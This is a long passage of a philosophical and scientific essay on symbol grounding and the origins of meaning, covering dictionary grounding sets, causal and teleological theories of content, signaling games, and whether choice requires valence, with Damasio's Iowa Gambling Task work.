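1. "Good" is "not bad" and "dark" is "not light", so you can learn both.
2. "Eatable" is defined as "good", so you can learn that too.
3. "Fruit" is "eatable thing".
4. Now you are stuck, because "color" is "dark or light" and you don't know "or".

If someone teaches you "or", you can learn "color", then "red" and "yellow", and finally "apple", "banana" and "tomato". You need to know at least five words to learn all fifteen in the dictionary, because it has five separate loops. "Good" and "bad" define each other, as do "light" and "dark", while "not", "or" and "thing" are each defined by themselves. You can't learn the words in a loop unless you already know one of them. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that, in any dictionary, a set of words is a grounding set if and only if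 it contains at least one word from every loop.

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied the method to four dictionaries. They first removed every word that defined no other word, then every word that defined only removed words, and so on. They called what remained the *kernel* and searched it for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found | Share of words counted |
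|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |

The last two sets may not be quite the smallest, because the search becomes extremely slow for large dictionaries. The figures are much lower than an earlier estimate. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) put the smallest set at about half the kernel, or roughly 5% of the dictionary.

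All these numbers are rough because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored grammar and small words such as "if", and counted only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) explains that the first-meaning rule avoided having to work out which sense of a word a definition uses. The choice of sense can matter a lot. For example, Longman defines "dominant" as the fifth note of a musical scale, and lists sixteen meanings for "scale".

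The results also don't show which words people learn through their senses, because each dictionary has a huge number of smallest grounding sets, any of which would suffice. Blondin Massé and colleagues expected the grounding words to be more concrete than the rest. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that words in the large central part of the kernel are more common than words outside the kernel and that children learn them earlier, but that they are no more concrete on average.

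The toy dictionary has a more serious limitation with new inputs, because it defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit". A reader who has learned all fifteen words couldn't tell which of the two is in front of her. Real definitions are better, but a definition that is good enough for understanding a text may still lack the detail needed to recognise an unfamiliar object. Blondin Massé and colleagues conclude that "only the senses can reach the referent", the thing the word stands for.

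### Meanings supplied by the designer

In these simulations, the researchers chose the categories, supplied the names and corrected the mistakes. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi ruled out such help in a 2005 review of proposed solutions. Under their condition, a designer may not build meanings into the system in advance or supply them later. The system may use its own sensors and computing capacity, but it has to produce the meanings itself. Harnad's network fails this test if it learns "horse" from a trainer who already knows which animals are horses.

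The condition seems right for explaining how meanings first arose. It is too strict as a test of whether a system's symbols mean anything now, because children also learn "horse" from adults who know the word, and they see with eyes shaped by evolution. Harnad's mechanism doesn't strictly need a teacher. Cangelosi and colleagues say that creatures can learn their basic categories from the consequences of getting them wrong. For example, a forager who gets sick from eating a poisonous mushroom can learn to avoid that kind, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

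The computer scientist Luc Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved, citing experiments in which robots and simulated agents developed a shared vocabulary that no human wrote, over many rounds of interaction. In each round, two agents look at the same scene. The speaker picks an object, finds a category that sets it apart from the other things in view, and says its word for that category. If no existing category sets the object apart, the speaker creates one, and it invents a word if it has none. The hearer then points to the object it takes the word to mean. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the links they used between words and categories. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the right object and the hearer adjusts.

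This is a real advance on the trained networks because it includes a procedure for naming a kind that has no symbol. In the warehouse, such robots would soon have a word for the box of bees. But the word would only distinguish that box from whatever was nearby, so a robot could use it perfectly without knowing that bees need air. The robots also develop only the vocabulary, while the designers choose the game and decide what counts as success.

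*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) bases meaning entirely on agreement between users. It follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol means something *to someone*, and only a convention connects it to what it means. The paper therefore considers how well a system can pick up a new convention, invent one, fit it in with others, change one that is no longer useful, and explain its reasoning in terms of what the symbols mean. Each ability comes in degrees, and the researchers judged that the AI systems of 2021, now long out of date, were good mainly at picking up existing conventions.

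This account deals with cases that a feature filter can't settle. Edwin saw the aeroplane clearly, but he and the other islanders had to decide whether "ave" should cover it. Santoro and colleagues give examples of people making such decisions deliberately, such as mathematicians extending "number" to complex numbers. They also want a system to grasp why a rule exists. Otherwise, a program that must not discriminate by race could obey the letter of the rule and get nearly the same result by using people's neighbourhoods.

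For many new inputs, though, whether a group's decision about what to call something is a good one depends on facts that nobody chose. The islanders can agree to call an aeroplane an ave, but foragers can't make a poisonous mushroom safe by agreeing to call it edible.

### What connects a word to its object

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a purely computational mind could never acquire its first meanings. If it computes with meaningful symbols, the meanings were there before the computing began, so computing didn't produce them. If its symbols are meaningless, it starts with processes like those in a vending machine, which takes a coin and drops a can after a series of physical steps.

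Müller thinks that such processes can't attach a word to a thing, because any use of a word has many causes. Someone's use of "gold" is causally linked to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He argues that the speaker must want to refer to the metal in order to single it out, and that a system can't want this before anything has meaning for it. He concludes that anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer must accept that some meanings are inborn.

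Harnad could accept this conclusion, because his system isn't purely computational and he allows for inborn categories. Müller's claim about wanting is also open to doubt. In the mushroom simulation, the feedback depends on the mushrooms and not on the weather or the time of day, so training does some of the selecting without the forager wanting anything. But the feedback can't determine whether the call EAT stands for spotted things or edible things, because the spotted mushrooms in that world are exactly the edible ones.

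van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, holds that a causal connection through sensors is not enough to make a symbol *about* anything. Harnad says much the same of his first layer, whose copies no more mean horses than the image in a camera does. The donkey shows why this matters for new inputs. If the learner's word "horse" simply stands for whatever her filter accepts, then it stands for donkeys too, and she was right to call the donkey a horse. On that view she could never misapply the word. For her answer to be a mistake, something besides the filter has to make her word stand for horses alone.

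## Grounding through causal history and function

Two families of theories explain a symbol's meaning by its history. Causal theories hold that a word or mental state means what reliably causes it. Teleological theories, also called *teleosemantics*, hold that it means what it has the function of responding to or indicating. A thing's function here is whatever natural selection, learning or a similar process favoured it for doing. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive.

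Functions help explain error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. If the learner's word "horse" has the function of indicating horses, then she is wrong to call the first donkey a horse, even though her filter was always going to accept it. A coin toss is also arbitrary, but its result isn't wrong, because it has no function of indicating anything.

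### The disjunction problem

Suppose Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to explain why philosophers turned from resemblance to causes. On the simplest causal theory, a mental symbol means whatever causes it.

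This theory has the same trouble with mistakes as the view that "horse" stands for whatever the learner's filter accepts. If cows on dark nights also cause someone to think "horse", then on this theory the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night". Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". It also arises when nobody has made a mistake. If Mick's talk of his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat, Scott's thought is about the cat, even though talk of dogs caused it.

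An obvious repair is to count only what causes the symbol under normal conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. That excludes the cow, but not the donkey the learner meets at noon or the pattern of light on her retina, which causes "horse" in daylight as surely as the horse does.

Fred Dretske repaired the account by adding functions. In his terms, a state *indicates* something if, given certain background conditions, the probability of that thing is 1 whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels rang them. A state *represents* what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function when learning or selection recruits it to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. After that, the state can occur without the thing it represents, and it is then in error.

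Dretske saw a difficulty in certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske answered that a creature's states have a definite meaning only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of signals covers all the ways. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. Fodor objected that nothing marks the point at which recruitment ends, even though a response to a new animal helps to determine the meaning before that point and is an error after it.

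That objection is weaker against a program whose training ends on a known date. But we can know when the meaning became fixed without knowing whether the training fixed it as "horse" or as "hornless animal with a plain coat".

Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on functions. He pointed out that cows on dark nights cause "horse" only because horses do. If horses didn't cause the symbol, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still cause it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*, and on his account the symbol means the cause on which the others depend.

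This works for an adult who takes the cow for a horse, but less clearly for the learner and her donkey. Altering her filter so that only short-eared animals trigger "horse" would break the link with donkeys and keep the link with horses, but altering it so that only long-eared animals trigger the word would do the reverse. Neither link seems to depend on the other, since both animals trigger the word by having no horns and a plain coat. Fodor could reply that she says "horse" only because she takes the donkey for a horse, but that relies on what "horse" means to her, which the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that attempts to pick out the right causes repeatedly risk assuming meaning in this way. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* finds a separate problem with his assumption about which properties of a thing do the causing.

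### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan explained a state's meaning by what uses it rather than by what causes it. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers survive only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that she doesn't require the splash to have been a perfectly reliable sign. Danger only had to be present often enough for diving to benefit the beavers.

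Millikan's account offers an answer to the disjunction problem. A cow on a dark night may cause someone to say "horse", but the occasions when people acted on the word and the animal was a cow don't help explain why the habit of using it survived. The objection is that success also depended on many other conditions. A frog gains nothing from catching an infected fly, or from catching a healthy one while a crow stands beside the frog. Taken strictly, Millikan's account seems to imply that the frog's visual state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

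David Papineau starts with desires, and holds that a desire's content is the result that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is then whatever has to be true for the action it leads to to satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the
 belief is that there is food in the fridge. This theory has trouble with new desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. The first person to want this would have a desire with no history of success, and so apparently with no content. Papineau can say that such desires are built from familiar concepts, but he then has to explain why the desire to dance is built from parts and the belief about the fridge is not.

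Karen Neander again explains meaning by causes, but counts only those that a sense organ has the function of responding to. A tomato's redness and the light it reflects both act on the eye. She holds that natural selection favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the redness, and not the other way round, so the resulting perceptual state means red. The same reasoning rules out the pattern on the learner's retina as the meaning.

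### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly. If an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what its visual state means.

Millikan holds that the state means frog food, because it helped the frog's ancestors only when it led them to food. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore mistaken. On Neander's theory, the state means something small, dark and moving, so the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. She argues that a frog's eyes don't react to nutritional value, and that selection can't favour a sensitivity no frog has had. Frogs can still be wrong on her theory, as when one with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand. Nicholas Agar combines the two views and proposes that the state means small, dark,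 moving food.

Fodor thought that selection could not determine whether the animal represents flies or small, dark moving things. If all the flies in the pond were small, dark moving things and vice versa, then snapping at either was equally useful. This is Goodman's problem about green and grue, except that the evidence fitting both descriptions comes from the history of an animal's ancestors rather than from examined emeralds.

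The usual reply is that selection favours a trait *for* some of its effects and not for others that accompany them. Hearts pump blood and make noise, for example, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply helps with grue, since no eye has been sensitive to the date on which someone first examines an emerald. It helps less with the frog, because its ancestors got nutritious food by detecting small, dark things, so both the detecting and the eating contributed to their survival. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to this family of theories is that functions are indeterminate in some such way.

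Millikan and Neander agree about the frog's history but differ over which part of it determines the content, so the history alone doesn't show whether snapping at the pellet was an error. Neander defends her choice by citing vision science, which describes animals as detecting visible features first and anything hidden behind them later. That seems right for the visual system, but Millikan's answer is more useful for judging whether the frog did what frogs need to do.

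Paul Pietroski used an invented species, the kimu, to object to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy the sight and climb a hill each morning to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means roughly "no snorf this way". If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will walk up to it. Millikan has to say that they misjudged where the snorf were, though they may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one. Neander can say that they correctly saw something red and were killed because they approached it.

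### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett's example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a certain physical state, which its makers would describe as "US quarter here now". It sometimes accepts a metal disc instead, and this counts as a mistake only because the designers and owners wanted quarters. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and the machine can't tell the two apart. It goes into the same state as before, but its owner now wants quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter counts as a mistake.

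According to Dennett, who also credits Millikan with this view, what the state meant when the machine accepted its first balboa depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it accepts balboas, accepting that first coin was correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance there meant nothing, though someone might soon put the machine to use. Nothing inside the machine distinguishes it from one made to order for Panama. In a doubtful case, he thinks, there is no deeper fact about what the state meant.

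Few people would object to this account of vending machines, but Dennett argues that it is also true of people. In his thought experiment, someone who wants to see the year 2401 has an engineer put them to sleep inside a large robot. To protect its passenger for four centuries, the robot has to find energy, foresee dangers and bargain with rival robots. It learns and forms plans of its own, some of them bad for the passenger. Dennett says that if the robot's states have only derived meaning because it exists to preserve somebody else, then so do ours, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes.

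Dennett draws the same conclusion about indeterminacy from an imaginary tribe whose word "glug" stands for an explosive gas in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call it glug. Dennett holds that, before they learned chemistry, there was no fact about whether this was a mistake.

Dennett's claim that our meanings are derived is the weaker half of his argument. A calculator's display has derived meaning because a person interprets it. Natural selection is not an interpreter, and a teleological theory that treated it as one would be explaining meaning in terms of meaning. Our states may therefore depend on their history for meaning without needing an interpreter. Dretske accepted that an artifact could acquire meaning of its own, but only after its states had gotten their functions from what it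 learned. Dennett replied that if learning can do this in one lifetime, selection can do it over many, so innate states should have as good a claim to meaning of their own. That reply also removes part of the contrast between people and machines.

Indeterminacy is harder to dismiss, but it may not affect every case. On Neander's approach, the vending machine's state would mean "disc of this size, weight and metal" in both countries, because the coin tester responds to those properties and has never been sensitive to which government issued the coin. This meaning is definite, but a good enough counterfeit also fits it, so accepting one would not be an error. For "glug", there may be nothing comparable that settles the meaning.

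Fodor and John Searle thought that vending machines were irrelevant, because people's thoughts really do mean one thing and not another. This view appeals partly because we seem to know directly what we mean, a thought Kripke voices in his discussion of plus and quus. But the feeling of knowing would be the same whichever gas "glug" stood for, so it can't settle what the word means. Others accept much of Dennett's picture without the general thesis that thoughts are indeterminate. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that this thesis, which comes from W. V. Quine, has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests.

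### A signal that starts with no meaning

People chose the vending machine for its function, but in a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a signal can acquire a function without anyone assigning it one. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with a series of British invasions, some by land and some by sea. A sender sees which kind is coming and shows one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and prepares for a land or sea invasion. If the preparation fits the invasion, both get a reward. As *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out, the receiver doesn't know in advance what the signals mean and has to learn from the rewards.

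Lewis assumed that the players were rational and understood the game. According to *Communication and Representation* (2020), Brian Skyrms showed that neither assumption is necessary. In one simple version, the players only draw balls from urns:

1. The sender has an urn for each kind of invasion, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. She draws from the urn for the invasion she sees and shows that signal.
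2. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". He draws from the urn for the signal he sees and prepares accordingly.
3. If he is right, each of them puts the ball back with another of the same kind. If he is wrong, they just put the balls back.

At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the invasion is by land, she shows A, and he prepares for land. Her land urn now holds two A balls and one B, and his A urn holds two "land" balls and one "sea". The chance of success in the next land invasion is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%. For a sea invasion it falls to 5/12, or about 42%. If land and sea invasions are equally likely, the average chance of success has risen from 50% to a little over 51%.

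These small advantages build on one another. One computer run of an equivalent game ended with 9,941 successes in 10,000 rounds. Another run settled on the opposite code, with the two signals swapped. Neither player needs to know what A stands for, yet once the code settles, A has a function that explains why they keep using it. Showing A before a sea invasion is then an error. William Harms noted how close this is to Millikan's theory. A programmer still decides what earns a reward in the simulation, whereas survival determines this for beavers.

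Some indeterminacy remains even here, because A could be either a report that the invasion is coming by land or an order to defend the land. The rewards fit both readings, since invasion by land and defense of the land have always occurred together.

Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the British invade by air. The sender gets a new urn with one A and one B, and each of the receiver's urns gets one ball marked "air". If the receiver's A urn already holds about 5,000 "land" balls, he will prepare for an air attack about once in 5,000 draws from it, and every further land invasion lowers the odds. Even if he overcame these odds, two signals can't distinguish three kinds of invasion. The code's history makes both A and B wrong signals for an air invasion, but it doesn't establish a right one.

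The players do better if they can make up signals. *Inventing new signals* (Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell, 2012) added this ability to the game. Ventura's *Signaling in an Unknown World* describes a version in which the sender's urns also contain a black ball. When she draws it, she tries a signal that she has never used. The receiver has no habits about this signal, so old successes no longer get in the way, but he still has to guess his first response. With three possible responses, he has one chance in three of picking the right one. They keep the signal if he picks correctly and drop it otherwise.

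Whether players learn to communicate also depends on how fast new states appear. Ventura's players meet new states at a slowing rate, and they learn to communicate as long as they balance inventing signals against forgetting them. J. McKenzie Alexander found that when new states kept arriving at a constant rate, players who used the standard learning rules could not keep up. Players who gave less weight to old rewards could, but the meanings of their signals drifted. That seems hard to avoid, because the accumulated rewards that make a signal right or wrong also keep players attached to it when circumstances change.

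### What history settles in a new case

History settles whether a response is correct for many new instances of a known kind. A fly that hatched this morning is food, and it is also small, dark and moving, so all the theories count the frog's response as correct. They disagree when a new object has only one of two properties that used to occur together, even if it looks like a familiar kind. The pellet, for example, is small, dark and moving but is not food.

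A new combination of known symbols has a definite meaning if each part has its own history and there is an established way of combining them. The label FRAGILE AND FROZEN meets both conditions. However, *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* argues that standard players in signaling games can coordinate using signals made of several parts without retaining the information each part carries. It also constructs players for whom each part keeps its meaning when another part changes. Even when the parts keep their meanings, history determines what the label means but not where to put a fragile, frozen parcel in a cold store without shelves.

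When a kind has no symbol, history can at most rule out the existing symbols, though it can sometimes do so where past use could not. If the islanders kept the word "ave" because it led them to eggs and meat, Millikan could say that Edwin is wrong to call the aeroplane an ave, whichever way he first saw it. If the word was only ever useful for pointing at things in the sky, Edwin is right. If it served both purposes, the aeroplane is another "glug". In all three cases, Edwin could not learn from the word's history what else to call the aeroplane, or whether to run from it.

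A standard of error is most useful after the situation changes, because nothing about the symbols themselves looks wrong. If "cold store" has the function of getting frozen food to a cold place, sending ice cream there after the power cut is a mistake, even if nobody notices. The warehouse program gets that function from its programmer, but a program that had learned the rule from rewards might have it in its own right. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have extended theories of this kind to language models. Functions can also change with the situation. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some theorists count only recent selection. That doesn't identify the day the vending machine's state stopped being about quarters.

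The warehouse program would send the ice cream to the warm room whether or not its history made this an error. The error could change the program's next choice only if the melted ice cream affected the program in some way.

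## Whether choice needs something to matter to the system

A programmer could easily make the warehouse program respond to the melted ice cream. Staff could type in the number of spoiled parcels each evening, and the program could avoid the rooms with the highest numbers. But a program that sought out those rooms would need the same information, so the first program would avoid them only because somebody had decided that spoilage is bad.

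Knowing what symbols refer to isn't enough for choosing. Heylighen and Beigi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness*, repeat a philosopher's example of a railway timetable, which lists when each train will reach each city but not which city you want to visit. *Valence* is the property that makes a state count as good or bad for the system in it. On one view, a system without valence could understand a new situation completely and still have no reason to do one thing over another.

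### The motivational regress

Some behaviour doesn't involve comparing outcomes at all. A bacterium moves towards food by responding to chemicals around it, and a person's hand jerks away from a hot stove before the pain arrives. Fixed responses like these go wrong when circumstances change, such as when the food is next to a predator. An animal that can imagine several courses of action should do better, provided it can tell which is best. The argument that something must matter to such an animal has five steps:

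1. A flexible planner chooses by comparing outcomes, so it has to rank them as better or worse.
2. Many outcomes get their value from others. Hunting is worth doing because it provides food, and food is worth having because it prevents starvation.
3. A chain of borrowed value has to end somewhere, or there is nothing to borrow.
4. A neutral report cannot end it. A planner that receives the message "water reserves: 3%" could note the figure and do nothing.
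5. So some states must move the planner by themselves, without getting their value from a further goal.

The claim about neutral reports is the weak step, because a report's effect depends on the system that receives it. If a program subtracts points for low water, a reading of "3%" is enough to change its plan. Similarly, a chess program ranks positions by its estimated chance of winning without computing a reason to win, so the regress stops at a line of code.

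A defender of the argument might reply that a truly flexible planner could question any goal, including winning. But then it could question hunger too, as people on hunger strike do. The defender can say that hunger still gives the strikers a reason to eat, so the questioning of goals can stop there. A penalty in a program's score, though, also still counts when something else outweighs it.

Another reply is that evolution could not have installed a single coded objective. An animal designed to maximise its fitness would have to know how each option would affect that fitness. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues point out in *The value of consciousness* (2025) that no organism can work out its own fitness, because it depends on factors such as the size of the next generation's gene pool. Evolution had to build on drives that animals already had, such as hunger and fear. These drives can conflict,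 and the defender adds that any rule for settling the conflict would be another objective that needs a reason.

This is plausible as history, but it does not restrict a designer, who can write any objective. The point about conflicts is mistaken even for animals, because addition can settle conflicts. Suppose a warehouse robot gives a plan 5 points for each parcel delivered and subtracts 1 point for each percentage point its battery ends below 20%. One plan delivers four parcels and leaves the battery at 8%, so it scores 20 − 12 = 8. Another stops to recharge, delivers three parcels and leaves the battery at 30%, so it scores 15. The robot chooses the second plan, though its programmer may never have thought of either.

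The robot's score has a different weakness. A coded objective can rank any number of new plans and still fail to count a new kind of harm. For example, a plan that leaves a box of live bees to suffocate loses no points, because nobody assigned the bees any value in the score.

Valence might do better here. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that the unpleasantness of pain lets an animal generalise across causes that have little else in common. A burn, a thorn and a fall all hurt, and so might something the animal has never met before. Feelings also let it compare unlike things, as when rats put up with cold to get tastier food. But both abilities require only a signal that many kinds of damage can trigger and that the animal weighs against other signals. Whether people choose badly without such signals is a question for neurology.

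### Elliot and the card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio began his work on emotion and reasoning with a patient he called Elliot. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, Elliot had been an intelligent and successful professional. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, left him still intelligent but unable to run his life. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reported that Elliot could think of many ways to handle an imagined social problem, but said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested one, the patient accepted it at once.

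Like the planner in the regress argument, these patients have plenty of information but nothing to settle the choice. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio explained such cases by proposing that people learn to connect feelings with the results they expect from an action. A bad feeling about an expected result then acts as an alarm, and a good one as an incentive. These feelings are called *somatic* markers because they involve bodily changes such as sweating or a tightening stomach.

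Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the card game their group designed to measure the problem. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many turns they will get. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) report the penalties for the first ten cards in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

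| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, the group measured how much players sweated in the five seconds before each choice and periodically stopped the game to ask what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the fiftieth card and could explain the game by about the eightieth. They began to sweat ahead of risky choices and to prefer the good decks before they had a hunch. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated after wins and losses but not in anticipation, and they kept choosing badly. Several worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

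That last result matters most for grounding because those patients knew what the decks were and what would happen if they chose from them. Their failure therefore did not come from a missing connection between symbols and things.

*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the claim that feelings guide people before knowledge does. The two psychologists ran the game with two groups of twenty healthy players. One group answered the original open-ended questions, and the other had to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Answers to the detailed questions showed that players knew a good deal about the decks much earlier than Damasio's group had thought. Players described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players already know which decks are good, their choices can be explained without an unconscious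 feeling.

Bechara and colleagues answered that the hypothesis had never required the feelings to be unconscious or to come before knowledge. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew the right answer did not sweat. Maia and McClelland's study could not settle this, because it included no patients and did not measure sweating.

Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks look good at first, since deck B pays $100 a card until the ninth card costs $1,250. Players therefore have to unlearn an early preference, which some patients with this kind of damage have trouble doing. Bechara and colleagues objected that unlearning itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. They added that the patients did switch away from a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They cited a statistical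 analysis that suggests the latest result influenced the patients more than the full history of results did. On that reading, outcomes still mattered to the patients, but the effect wore off too quickly.

Healthy players are not a very good standard either. In Chiu and colleagues' reanalysis, the group that answered the original questions chose the losing deck B about as often as the winning deck D (27.00 and 27.95 times out of 100), but chose deck A only 14.40 times. Decks A and B lose the same amount over ten cards, but B does so with a single penalty. The players seem to have avoided frequent losses at least as much as large ones.

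The role of the body is also in doubt. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the field, points out that in Damasio's account the bodily response follows an evaluation of the reward or punishment. The squirrel's brain must judge the cat dangerous before the squirrel's body reacts. The bodily response may help to pass that judgement on, but it can't be its source.

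Damasio's evidence supports the claim that people need some form of valuation to choose well, and that knowing the facts does not supply it. It does not show that every system that chooses needs feelings. A short program could track the average result for each deck and pick the deck with the highest. After ten cards from each, the averages would be −$25 for A and B and +$25 for C and D, so the program would choose C or D. Bechara and colleagues report that on some tasks patients with impaired emotions decide better than healthy people.

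### Feeling your way

The card game has only four options, and each deck's result over ten cards stays the same. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the neuropsychologist Solms (2019) extends the role of feeling to situations that the organism could not predict. He regards feeling as the most basic form of consciousness and an extension of *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature within survivable limits.

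Breathing shows why feelings might be useful in new situations. You usually breathe without thinking about it, but if a room fills with smoke, you feel desperate for air and might open a window, crawl along the floor or break down a door you have never seen before. The feeling doesn't determine which of these you try, but you can use it to judge whether what you are trying brings enough relief, and change course without having a rule for that particular room.

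Solms uses children born without most of the cerebral cortex as evidence that feeling does not depend on sophisticated thought. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five such children and saw them smile, laugh, fuss and show preferences for familiar toys and people. By contrast, very small injuries to part of the brainstem can cause a coma. Solms infers that the brainstem generates feeling. The usual alternative is that the brainstem switches consciousness on but does not produce it. The children's behaviour is harder to explain on that view, though it is only indirect evidence of what they feel.

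Solms's theory goes further and identifies good feelings with falls in expected uncertainty and bad feelings with rises. Expected uncertainty is the average surprise over everything that might happen. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise and an event with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

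This seems wrong for some kinds of news. Suppose a patient has four equally likely diagnoses, so her uncertainty is two bits. A test then makes one of them 97% likely and each of the others 1% likely. Her uncertainty has fallen to about 0.24 bits, but if the likely diagnosis is the fatal one, the news will upset her.

The answer in this family of theories is that a body has built-in expectations of staying alive and well. Dying is extremely surprising relative to those expectations, even when it is likely. Heylighen and Beigi object to this wording, in which a hungry animal doesn't want to eat but "predicts" that it will eat and acts to make the prediction come true. Whichever word is right, the theory treats the value as fixed in advance. Evolution fixed it, but evolution has the same role in the argument as the chess program's line of code.

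Feeling and unpredictability can also occur separately. Heylighen and Beigi describe someone strolling through a museum, fully aware of each step on a smooth and perfectly predictable floor. For the opposite case, the psychologist Brian Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, describes an experiment in which researchers swung a hammer at briefly lit points along a line. They hit the points just as quickly and accurately when the flash came during an eye movement and they were not aware of seeing it. Earl still agrees that consciousness is useful when automatic responses are unsuitable. He thinks it supplies the information for a flexible response, which the brain then works out unconsciously.

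A warehouse program could use some of Solms's idea without having feelings. If the staff usually report one spoiled parcel a day and the figure jumps to forty, the program could stop relying on its rules, try different rooms and keep the changes that bring the figure down. It would stop sending ice cream to the warm room without detecting that the power was off.

But the program depends on the right thing being reported to it, and so do people. Breathlessness is mainly a response to a build-up of carbon dioxide. Carbon monoxide causes no such build-up and has no smell, so people in a house with a faulty boiler can die without feeling any need for air. Breathlessness evolved as a warning of dangers that our ancestors commonly faced, and it doesn't detect carbon monoxide, just as the robot's score doesn't register the bees.

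### A network with something at stake

Neither the card-playing program nor the warehouse program suffers if it chooses badly. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to give a neural network something to lose, on the theory that this would make it adapt better. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits. It could gain or lose *learning rate*, which determines how much each mistake changes the network's connections. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, new examples wipe out what it has learned.

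The rate started at 0.005. After every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the digit in front of it or reject it. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate by a tenth of its starting value, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it by the same amount. The decision had four steps:

1. The network identifies the digit, say as a 7, and so predicts that ingesting it will raise the rate.
2. A copy of the network trains on up to a hundred recent images at the higher rate, and its accuracy on them is recorded.
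3. Another copy does the same at the current rate.
4. The network ingests the digit if the higher rate gave better accuracy, and otherwise leaves it.

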